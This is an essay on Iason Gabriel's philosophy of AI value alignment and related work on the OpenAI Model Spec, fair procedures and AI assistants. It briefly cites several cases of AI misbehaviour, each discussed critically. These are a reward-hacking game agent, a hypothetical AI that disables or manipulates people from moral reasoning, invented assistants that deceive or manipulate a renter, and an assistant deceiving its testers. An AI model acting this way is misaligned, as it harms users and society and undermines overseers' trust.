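# Iason Gabriel and the work of political philosophers in AI labs

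## Iason Gabriel and the question of what AI should be aligned with

Iason Gabriel is a political philosopher at the AI lab Google DeepMind, where he leads the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium*. He holds an Oxford doctorate in political philosophy, taught philosophy at the university, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to the biography in MINT Research's *Iason Gabriel*. A career profile, me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, lists August 2017 as the date he joined DeepMind. Much of his work there concerns the problem AI researchers call alignment.

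Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct meet a stated standard for what they ought to be. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates a technical question from a normative one. The technical question is how to build a system that reliably follows a given standard. The normative question is which standard the system ought to follow, and who may decide. One example of a technical failure is a case he cites from the computer game CoastRunners, in which an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A normative failure occurs when a system follows its standard exactly but the standard is a bad one.

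The difficulty of the normative question depends on how ambitious the aim is. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from the maximalist aim of finding the best scheme for a whole society or the world. He suspects that the minimalist aim will ultimately not be enough, because a system could be safe and reliable but still far from what people want.

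In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) grant that no large technology is value-neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely. They argue that AI differs because it can respond to its surroundings in ways its makers did not specify. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an AI system is compassionate, meaning how it would act across a range of circumstances, whereas one can only ask whether a car was designed with compassion.

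### The simple thesis

An engineer might hope to take the two questions one at a time, first building a system that can follow any standard and then giving it whichever values people settle on. Gabriel calls this the "simple thesis". Some people who hold it also assume, without fully arguing for it, that the philosophical work can be done later.

Half of his case against it concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Consequentialist theories have a similar structure, since they judge acts by their results. Under act utilitarianism, the best known of them, the right act is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number of sentient creatures, and a programmer can treat that almost directly as a reward to maximise. Rights fit this method less easily, because a right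 forbids doing certain things to a person even when the total gain would be large.

Suppose designers give an agent the reward B − λV, where B is the benefit it produces, V is the number of rights it violates, and λ is the penalty for each violation. The agent then gains from violating a right whenever doing so adds more than λ to B. Raising λ makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Designers could instead forbid violations outright and let the agent maximise B within those limits, but Gabriel notes that they would have to specify the limits completely in advance, and that the resulting agents tend to respect them only approximately. He thought Kantian moral theories would be even harder to implement, because an agent has to understand what a reason is, and test its reasons, before it knows how to act.

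The other half of Gabriel's case is that designers still have to choose values even if a system learns them from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, a system observes behaviour and infers which reward that behaviour would maximise. Designers must still decide whose behaviour goes into the data, whether to leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists, and who counts as a moral expert worth imitating. More data will not settle these questions, because it only shows what people do and believe, and they may be mistaken.

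Gabriel wrote with game-playing agents in mind, so today's language models are a fair test of what he said about reinforcement learning. They first learn to predict text, and only then go through reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score their answers. Developers also give them principles in ordinary prose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* first presented the text as guidance for the researchers and trainers who run the scoring. By the time of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI was training the models themselves to follow the principles. Many of these are prohibitions, and the models can discuss them and apply them to new cases. Gabriel had remarked in a footnote that offering reasons for action would seem to need an advanced grasp of natural language, which systems now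 have.

So his doubt about specifying duties has held up poorly, but his doubt about guaranteeing them still stands. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models still depart from the text. Training can teach conduct that conflicts with it, no training covers every situation, and a model may produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in a new situation. These failures aren't specific to rights and duties, since a utilitarian system could generalise just as badly. The idea that reward-maximising training favours consequentialist values therefore has less support than it had in 2020.

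The broader point, that the training method affects which values a model ends up with, has held up better. In 2025 OpenAI had a model rank answers by how well they fitted the Spec, and warned that the rankings would vary with the choice of model. The Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted it.

Gabriel's argument that somebody must decide whose values count still holds almost entirely, because people write the principles used in training. OpenAI also holds that intelligence alone cannot tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make. The simple thesis, that values can be loaded later, is still partly true. A company can now revise a document and train its next model on the new version, which is much closer to loading values later than anything available to Gabriel when he wrote, and he did say that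 openness to many values was worth designing for. But the developer has to choose some text before that training starts, so the philosophical work cannot be left until later.

### Six possible targets

People who agree that AI should do "what we want" often mean different things by it. Gabriel distinguishes six meanings, mostly for the case of one person and one system. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant (a system that plans and carries out actions for a user who directs it in ordinary language) for a plan to lose ten kilos in three weeks before a family wedding. She mentions that her sixteen-year-old daughter will follow it too. Losing weight that fast would endanger both of them. The definitions below are Gabriel's, and the responses apply them to this example.

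| Target | The agent does… | What the woman gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "what I instruct it to do" | The three-week plan, for two people, as ordered |
| Expressed intentions | "what I intend it to do" | A plan for looking her best at the wedding, minus anything likely to put her in hospital, which she presumably did not mean |
| Revealed preferences | "what my behaviour reveals I prefer" | More crash diets, if those are what she reads about every night |
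| Informed preferences | "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed" | A slower plan, if knowing the risks would change her mind; the fast one, if it would not |
| Interests | "what is in my interest, or what is best for me, objectively speaking" | Help with eating well, perhaps a push to see a doctor, and no crash plan however clearly she understands the risks |
| Values | "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society" | It depends on the principles: perhaps a frank warning and some room to choose for herself, but no such plan for her daughter |

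Following instructions fails because people never spell out everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. An assistant could instead act on what the person meant, but the woman may have meant everything she asked for, including the risks. Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and an assistant that faithfully serves people's intentions will serve those too. Gabriel also has the practical worry that when a system works much faster than people can direct it, they will often have formed no intention for it to follow.

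Revealed preferences, the wants that an observer infers from behaviour, address only the practical worry, because they can guide a system when nobody has given it an order. They are no better than intentions at preventing harm, and arguably worse, which is a problem for anyone who reads the six targets as successive improvements. Gabriel's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that each target be inadequate by itself. He points out that many reward functions fit any stretch of behaviour, and that a system can choose among them only by making contested assumptions about how rational people are. Emergencies are rare, so behaviour gives little evidence of what people would want in one. People also want things that hurt them, and they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. Their preferences adapt to circumstances too, and Gabriel quotes the economist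 Amartya Sen on how people with few opportunities reconcile themselves to deprivation and so come to want less than they are owed.

The assistant could instead consider what the woman would prefer if she had full information and reasoned clearly. This would correct her mistakes but not rule out bad goals, because on David Hume's view a person can reason flawlessly towards any goal, including self-harm. Philosophers such as Kant and Derek Parfit hold that goals themselves can be irrational. On their view, someone who neglects health and friends to count blades of grass is irrational however much they want to count them. Gabriel does not pursue this approach because its supporters agree on so little about which goals reason requires.

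Interests are a firmer basis for alignment because people disagree less about the worth of health, shelter and friendship than about the nature of rationality, and because an assistant that looked after the woman's interests would not help her starve. Gabriel thinks that, as a rough limit, acceptable AI should be safe and avoid damaging human interests. But he objects that people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest. Theft may benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent person may spare a society violence. Knowing what is good for each person also does not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, or whether animals and people not yet born should count.

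That leaves values, by which Gabriel means what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He thinks designers can align AI with values without first establishing that moral facts exist. In practice a system can only align with somebody's beliefs about value, and a community's moral beliefs help its members cooperate whether or not moral facts support them. He favors values mainly because principles can take the other targets into account. An assistant built on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm someone else, would follow its user's directions unless doing so would harm others. Principles can also cover justice between people, as well as things such as the natural world that may matter apart from anybody's wants or interests.

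Gabriel therefore proposes principle-based alignment, in which AI follows principles that leave room for a user's direction but set limits on it. He favors values over the alternatives partly because values can incorporate them, but this leaves a great deal undecided. Under Mill's principle, the woman could have the crash plan for herself but not for her daughter, whereas under a principle that put health above choice, she could not have it at all. Gabriel's definition even allows the values to come from either the individual or society, and a woman who admired fasting saints would supply very different values from her doctor. He settles the form of a good answer but leaves its content to whoever chooses the principles, and he regards that choice as a matter of fair procedure more than of moral discovery.

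### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI's latest revision of its Model Spec combines most of the same targets. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they must go beyond their specific instructions and understand human intentions and values. The spec now groups its guidance under five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and work with care. OpenAI calls the first of these the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care covers attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, respect for social and professional norms, and work that people can rely on.

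Intent comes first in the list, but hard rules can override it. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model subject to both. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top, most of which prohibit such things as contributing to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking. In Gabriel's terms, these rules are values that a company defines. Instructions rank below them, and the model should follow these in letter and spirit, so OpenAI treats instructions and intentions as a single target. Past conversations and memories help the model interpret what a user wants, so revealed preference serves as evidence but has no authority of its own. The model may not slant an answer merely because it guesses that the user would like to hear it.

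Informed preferences get the most careful treatment. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think, but it may not treat its prediction of second thoughts as the user's decision, since that would risk paternalism. A person's interests are handled similarly, in that concern for their welfare is mostly a reason for warnings and better suggestions unless a hard rule applies.

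The woman with the wedding would probably get a clear warning and an offer of a slower plan. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as letting people be idiots once the model has told them so. On that reading, she could then insist, unless the hard rules on physical harm covered her case. Her daughter's position is different because she has not asked for anything, and OpenAI wants models to weigh the foreseeable consequences of what they do.

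This is close to the structure Gabriel recommended, in which humans direct the model within a moral framework. OpenAI departs from him on what the model's goals should be. It wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own initiative. If it trained models to obey or refuse according to its view of the social good, it said, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. That concern is reasonable, although the company also decides moral questions, on a smaller scale, whenever it writes a hard rule. Gabriel wanted people with different beliefs to widely endorse the framework, and an open comment process inside OpenAI, even with public feedback, is a weak version of that.

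Mowshowitz makes a more practical complaint, that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. He finds the new Spec much like the old one in substance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

### Whether moral principles make AI safe

Gabriel's limits and OpenAI's hard rules both rely heavily on duties not to harm. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that such duties protect people less than they seem to. He grants, for the sake of argument, that engineers can give a powerful system any moral principles they like. He argues that the system could follow those principles perfectly and still unduly harm or endanger humans.

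D'Alessandro's target is deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are required or wrong for reasons other than the overall good they do. In a popular moderate version, the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. One may not kill one person to save another, but perhaps one may to save a million. D'Alessandro applies this to having children. A child will feel both pain and pleasure, and whoever creates the child helps to cause both. If harm is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, and the benefits of a typical life are not far greater than its pains, then having children is wrong. Most people would conclude that one of the premises is false, but D'Alessandro worries that an AI system might act on the argument.

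Defenders of deontology usually say that duties bind each agent's own acts, so a system with these beliefs would decline to help with procreation and leave everybody else alone. D'Alessandro replies that the system might foresee people using it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, and might disable the 10¹⁰ people now alive to avoid helping to create 10²³ lives or more. Or it might harm nobody directly and persuade a small group of leaders to adopt its view.

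Adding a rule such as "never kill" does not clearly fix this. Almost every act carries some tiny chance of causing a death, so a ban on all such acts would leave the system unable to do almost anything. A ban that applies only above some level of risk needs an arbitrary threshold, and it gives the system no basis for choosing between two forbidden options, such as a thousand deaths and human extinction. D'Alessandro thinks safety should come first when the possible harm is catastrophic, but he does not conclude that moral alignment is pointless.

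Gabriel's proposal avoids much of this. He rejects the plan of finding one true moral theory and building it into machines, and people of many different beliefs seem unlikely to endorse principles that condone the end of humanity. He also makes safety a boundary condition and expects that fair-minded people would want opportunities for human control. OpenAI has gone further in the same direction with a new section, welcomed by Mowshowitz, that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. A model that really did so would let people stop it if its reasoning about procreation led to strange conclusions.

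This reply depends on the model applying its principles roughly as people understand them. People who discover that their favourite theory permits a catastrophe tend to doubt the theory, and D'Alessandro thinks nobody can count on an AI system to do the same. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may well have learned to do this, but OpenAI's account of how training goes wrong is a reason not to rely on it.

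His puzzle about risk also applies to any list of prohibitions, whoever endorses it. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI responds by having the model weigh considerations, such as preferring reversible steps, keeping actions in proportion to the task, and avoiding bad surprises. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem. In the October revision, OpenAI also moved this guidance from its highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, even though it may make little difference in practice.

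## Choosing principles for AI when people disagree about values

Gabriel gives several reasons why a plan to identify the true moral theory and build it into AI systems would fail. If the plan worked, nobody would need a fair procedure for choosing principles.

First, nobody has established such a theory. Every leading candidate in Western philosophy either gives strongly counterintuitive answers in some known cases or leaves a great deal undecided. Gabriel allows that people might do better in future, after long reflection and perhaps with help from advanced AI.

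But even people who had found the truth about morality would have to convince everyone else of it. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that they could not expect to do so by evidence and reason alone, because people who reason well and in good faith still disagree about values. He called this reasonable pluralism. A more modest plan, in which designers weigh each moral theory by how likely it is to be true, fails for the same reason, since reasonable people will assign different probabilities.

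Building a single moral theory into AI would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, and Gabriel thinks that with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. He therefore calls the problem of alignment "political not metaphysical", adapting a phrase of Rawls's. People need shared principles only for AI, which each of them can accept while keeping their own beliefs about how to live.

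The objection to domination is the most important one here, because it would apply even to a theory that was certainly true. It is also a moral claim that assumes people are free and equal, and someone who believes that scripture should govern public life may not accept the conclusions Gabriel draws from that assumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), which introduces an interview with him, points out that any choice of procedure itself involves moral beliefs. Gabriel's approach still requires some moral agreement, though much less than agreement on a complete moral theory.

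### Three procedures

One procedure looks for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people already share but accept for different moral or religious reasons. Within one country, AI could follow the public's principles of justice, and critics of American parole algorithms already appeal to such principles. Gabriel thinks national principles will not be enough, because some societies widely support oppressive practices, decent groups with different moralities still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet.

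Gabriel sees human rights as the best candidate for a global consensus, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. However, rights against violence and interference have wide support but give an AI system little guidance on what to aim for. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also deal mainly with what states owe to individuals, and their implications for AI systems remain unclear.

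Published codes of AI ethics might provide another consensus. One survey of 84 documents found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, private industry had written the largest share, and Africa and South America had little part in them. People can also agree on the word "fairness" but disagree about whether it covers only biased procedures or also who gains and loses. Gabriel concedes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

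Another procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between winners and losers. A strong version would require AI to benefit the world's worst-off people before it counted as aligned. He concedes that people cannot choose principles without knowing what the principles are for. A personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps run public welfare may each need different principles, and in 2020 he thought it too soon to say what forms advanced AI would take. That is less of an obstacle now that people use AI in all these roles.

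The remaining procedure adds up people's views, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual judgments into collective ones. Suppose three people rank an assistant's priorities. Ann puts privacy first, then safety, then candour. Bo puts safety first, then candour, then privacy. Cy puts candour first, then privacy, then safety. The group prefers privacy to safety, safety to candour, and candour to privacy, each by two votes to one, so it has no top priority. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others proved that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some very mild conditions of reasonableness. Adding up views also cannot determine whose views should count.

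Gabriel is more hopeful about discussion and voting on high-level principles. A vote can confer legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, which a principle does not gain just by being good. But somebody must first decide who votes, in what forum, and whether as individuals or as states, and a vote on those questions would raise them again.

Gabriel thinks people could combine consensus, voting and the veil of ignorance. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. That warning is hard to reconcile with relying on consensus or voting, since both can endorse an injustice that most people accept. The veil of ignorance offers more protection, because somebody who might turn out to be a slave has a reason to reject slavery whatever the majority believes.

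### The veil of ignorance experiment

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect whoever ended up worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the highest overall return. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested which principle people behind the veil would choose for an AI assistant. Gabriel was the senior member of the group.

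They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analyzed the responses of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a bonus and was randomly assigned a rich or poor field. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, and the participant chose whether it should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew. The invented numbers below illustrate the choice.

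| Field | Trees without the assistant | Help the worst-off | Maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Poor | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Rich | 20 | 20 | 28 |
| Richest | 30 | 30 | 46 |
| Total | 65 | 77 | 89 |

A player who knows their field does best by choosing the principle that gives that field more trees. Behind the veil, each field is equally likely, so a player can expect an average of 22.25 trees from maximising and 19.25 from helping the worst-off. Someone who cares only about the average should therefore maximise, while someone focused on the worst case would help the worst-off, because the worst result is then 13 trees rather than 5.

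In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off. The odds ratios below divide the odds of that choice behind the veil by the odds in the control group. For example, if half the control group had made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of people behind the veil did.

| Study | Set-up | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
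| 1 | Written descriptions and bar charts | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | The same, with a larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | A harvesting game played in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 196 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the better estimate of the effect, which is moderate. The result with neutral labels suggests that the wording matters. Weidinger and colleagues think that people use words to reason morally, and that bar charts alone do not prompt enough moral reasoning. A less flattering possibility is that part of the effect came from the word "disadvantaged" itself. But the study with neutral labels had only 196 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

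After the harvest, participants learned which new field they had been randomly assigned and said which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off moved from a poor field to a rich one, so they would gain by switching principles. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of controls, who had known their fields were poor when they first chose. Many of the controls had probably chosen out of self-interest, which now favoured the other principle, so the difference is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. Most people who had chosen to maximise abandoned that principle when it stopped helping them, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil.

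Participants also explained their choices. In study 1, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But they gave their explanations after seeing the result, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The veil also still had an effect when participants knew that the other players were bots, which is odd because bots have no claim to fairness.

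A choice between two principles cannot show which principle people would want most. In earlier experiments, participants often favoured a guaranteed minimum combined with maximising beyond it, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such mixtures. The volunteers in their own study all lived in the United Kingdom, had completed at least 200 online studies, and were playing for a harvesting bonus of at most £1.50. They may not represent British people, and are even less likely to represent everyone AI affects.

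A bigger limitation is that the experiment hid people's positions but not their moral beliefs. It therefore tested whether the veil reduces self-interest among people who already agreed that more trees were better. Disputes about abortion or free speech involve conflicting moral beliefs, so the experiment provides little evidence that the veil would help resolve them.

### Treating claims fairly

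In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling apply the idea of fair procedure to two common accounts of alignment. The first is that AI should follow human intentions. The second is that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used in training. They argue that both accounts are incomplete because they give too little guidance to systems that work in many settings and affect many people. They also argue that both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects.

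An AI system that chooses a tenant for a landlord could carry out the landlord's intentions perfectly and still treat the applicants badly. Telling it to be harmless does not help much, since every rejection harms somebody and the system must still decide whom to reject. A rejected applicant has no reason to be satisfied with the explanation that the landlord wanted it that way, because she has a claim to fair treatment even though she never gave the system an instruction.

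Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. They think such principles can vary with the setting and can meet the standard of public justification, which requires that rules be defensible to everyone subject to them, whatever their wider beliefs. Gabriel applied the same standard in an earlier essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, where he also argued that AI in important social roles should support citizens' rights and give particular attention to the worst-off.

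People can still disagree about what fairness requires when some claims are stronger than others. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If one applicant's claim to a flat is three times as strong as another's, a lottery could give them chances of 75% and 25%. Always choosing the stronger claim would give the weaker one no weight, and if every landlord in a city used the same system, the same person could lose every time.

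*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites Gabriel and Keeling for a broad sense of misalignment that includes harmful effects on society. It objects that this sense lets observers call a system misaligned after the fact, over whatever period they like, and argues that people should set the target in advance. This is a good reason not to judge alignment by results alone. But people can also set principles in advance through a fair process, so the objection does not count against the main proposal.

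The problem is harder when people disagree about who has claims at all. Bales and Gabriel (2026) discuss political disagreement about AI consciousness, where some people may think an AI system has interests of its own and others may think it has none.

### Approximating an agreement

A fair process that consults everyone affected is far too slow for most decisions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, look for cheaper substitutes. Gabriel is one of the group. Contractualism, as they use the term, holds that people with different values can work out what to do by asking what they would agree to under ideal bargaining conditions. They offer one way to measure how good an agreement is, the Nash product:

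Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Here N is the number of people affected, and each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. Because the formula multiplies the gains, it favours agreements that benefit everyone. If benefits are measured in trees, both options in the invented harvest score zero, since each leaves two players with no gain. Giving every player three extra trees would add only 12 trees in total but score 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

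An AI system rarely has the time or information to find the best agreement. Levine and colleagues propose that it choose among methods that differ in accuracy and in the resources they use. It could get people to negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, simulate their negotiation, consider what would happen if everybody acted in the same way, or apply a rule from an earlier agreement. It should pick the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the value of the resources used. Suppose a rule has an expected benefit of 80 and uses resources worth 1, while a simulation has an expected benefit of 100 and uses resources worth 30. The system should apply the rule, because its net benefit is 79 and the simulation's is 70. If the benefits were ten times larger and the resources the same, the system should run the simulation, because its net benefit would be 970 and the rule's would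 be 799.

This is a sensible explanation of why an assistant should use simple rules for small matters and think harder about large ones. It is weaker as an account of fairness, because the Nash product measures gains from wherever people start, and someone with nothing to fall back on may gain from a very bad deal. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, which could help if the parties had to ignore their bargaining power. Even then, a simulation only predicts what people would accept, and they have not actually agreed to anything.

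### What dissenters have reason to accept

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, ask why anyone should accept an AI system's decision when they reasonably think it wrong. They hold that either of two reasons would be enough. People may have grounds to think the decision is probably correct, as when a patient defers to a surgeon, or the decision may come from a legitimate procedure, as when voters accept an election their side lost. They argue that three common ways of aligning AI provide neither.

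Crowdsourcing trains a system on many people's moral judgments. Its supporters can appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority is more reliable than its individual members if they judge independently and each is right more often than not. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. Engineers can check a face-recognition system against photographs of known people, but they have no agreed list of correct answers to moral controversies. If most people wrongly valued the young above the old, a system trained on their judgments would learn the same mistake.

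Crowdsourcing also differs from a vote, because people who label hundreds of transplant cases cannot know what policy a system will learn from their labels. In a referendum on whether past drug use should affect a patient's place in the queue for an organ, citizens can debate the policy and know what they are voting for. Schuster and Kilov make the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers using this method also tend to treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority view wins.

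A constitution, a written set of principles used to train a model or guide its behaviour, is more open to public debate. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and they cast 38,252 votes. Schuster and Kilov accept that a properly deliberative vote could give people reason to accept the principles, but deny that it would give them reason to accept the behaviour of a model trained on those principles. Voters might endorse "the common good" and then find that a sentencing system applies that principle by setting long prison terms for minor drug offences.

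Schuster and Kilov's argument against crowdsourcing is convincing, but it proves less against constitutions. Voters cannot predict how judges will apply a law either, yet the law can still be legitimate because people can appeal against a judge's decision and elect legislators who will change the law. Schuster and Kilov recognise this in their own proposal, which compares AI systems with unelected public health officials. People can accept these officials' decisions because elected bodies oversee them and because the officials can give reasons that others may contest. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to meet both conditions, and insist that the reasons a system gives must be the ones that produced its decision. So their case is strongest against a constitution with no outside oversight, and a fair vote on principles could still be part of a legitimate arrangement.

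### Applying the principles

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that a general principle rarely determines what to do in a particular case, even if everybody accepts it. When a user asks for a dangerous diet, for instance, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and somebody or something has to decide which matters more.

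Razeghi relies on evidence from Buyl and colleagues, whose *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines datasets in which annotators choose the better of two answers. In a large share of cases, the relevant principles conflict or favour neither answer, so the annotators must use their own judgment. They sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour the same answer. The label records only which answer was chosen, so a company can publish a list of principles while its annotators, human or AI, decide how much each one counts.

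Razeghi adds that tests can miss these decisions. A model may answer a hard request, refuse it or ask a question, and a test that scores answers somebody else wrote won't show how often the model does each. The possible error grows with the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far two probability distributions differ. If the distance between the test answers and the model's own is 0.1, the measured failure rate can be wrong by up to ten percentage points. Testers can largely avoid this problem by scoring what the model itself writes. The need for interpretation is harder to avoid, so Razeghi wants developers to record how they resolve conflicts and let others review those decisions. Mowshowitz complains that the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec often conflict, which suggests that developers would have many such decisions to record.

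Courts have dealt with similar problems for centuries. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2026) surveys ways of using law to align AI. An AI system could follow the legal rules that would bind a human in its place, such as the rules against fraud when marketing a product. It could use methods of legal interpretation, such as reasoning from precedent, to apply unclear principles. Developers could also copy legal structures, such as the rules on when an employee must check with an employer before acting.

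This partly answers both critics. In a working democracy, even people who dislike a law have reason to respect the process that produced it, and Schuster and Kilov found that kind of process missing. Courts also give reasons, and their past decisions make vague rules more definite, which helps with Razeghi's problem. But a model doesn't gain a judge's authority by reading its constitution the way a judge would, and people would still need somewhere to challenge its decisions.

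Law also leaves many choices open. A system working across borders may have to choose between the laws of its user's country, its developer's country and the countries of the people it affects. Some governments pass oppressive laws, which is one of Gabriel's reasons for looking beyond national principles. Much bad conduct is legal, and Kolt and colleagues offer law only as a "lower bound" that other approaches should build on. Lawyers disagree about whether to read a rule by its wording or by its purpose, so developers who borrow their methods must still choose between the two readings.

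## What an AI assistant owes its user, its developer and society

Even developers who have chosen their principles fairly must work out what an assistant owes to each person it affects. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set out to give the first systematic treatment of that question. The report, published that April, has more than 200 pages and 57 authors. Most worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google, and others came from universities such as Edinburgh, Oxford and Delft.

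*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an assistant by its purpose, which is to act for a user in line with that user's expectations. An assistant that sends the wrong email still counts as an assistant, though a faulty one. The definition does not require an assistant to be good for anyone, because Gabriel and his colleagues wanted people with different moral views to be able to use the definition. An assistant may decide how to pursue its user's goals, but it should not set goals of its own.

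Systems of this kind had only begun to appear in late 2023. The group wrote early because they thought that by the time the effects were certain, it would probably be too late to change them. As a result, much of the report is forecasting. They concede that experts wrote most of it, and that experiments and the views of affected people could fill in what they had missed.

### The four-party account

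Gabriel's six targets for alignment mostly concerned one person and one system. The 2024 report instead treats alignment as a relation between an AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. The kinds of misalignment below come from the report, but the examples are invented. They concern a woman called Maya who asks an assistant to negotiate the rent on a flat.

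| Kind of misalignment | What the assistant does for Maya |
|---|---|
| Favours the AI system over the user | It scores a point for every signed lease, so it talks her into a worse flat that is easier to get |
| Favours the AI system over society | To hurry her into signing, it convinces her that a nearby district is dangerous, and she spreads the rumour |
| Favours the user over society | It books every viewing slot so that nobody else can see the flat |
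| Favours the developer over the user | It steers her towards landlords who pay the developer a commission |
| Favours the developer over society | The developer saves money on identity checks, and fraudsters use the assistant to rent flats in other people's names |
| Favours society over the user | It sends her private messages to the security services before it will make an offer |
| Harms the user and benefits nobody | It misreads a date and she loses the flat |
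| Harms society and benefits nobody | A fault marks honest landlords as frauds, and their flats stand empty |

The landlord belongs to "society" here, as do the other people who want the flat. Some losses do not count as misalignment. Strong privacy protections might deprive a developer of valuable data, but Gabriel and colleagues regard that as a commercial problem. They also see no moral problem if a user frustrates the assistant's own goals, because they assume that such assistants have no moral standing.

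The list leaves out the case of an assistant that pursues its own goals at its developer's expense, for instance by deceiving the people who test it. The omission is serious because a developer that can't trust its tests will struggle to protect anyone else.

### What counts as undue favour

An assistant is supposed to take its user's side, so favouring the user cannot always be wrong. Suppose Maya would pay up to £1,300 a month and the landlord would accept as little as £1,100. Any rent in between leaves both better off than having no deal, but a lower rent benefits Maya at the landlord's expense. It seems acceptable for the assistant to bargain the rent down to £1,110, but not to invent a rival offer. If the assistant discovers that the landlord urgently needs money, it is harder to say whether it may exploit this.

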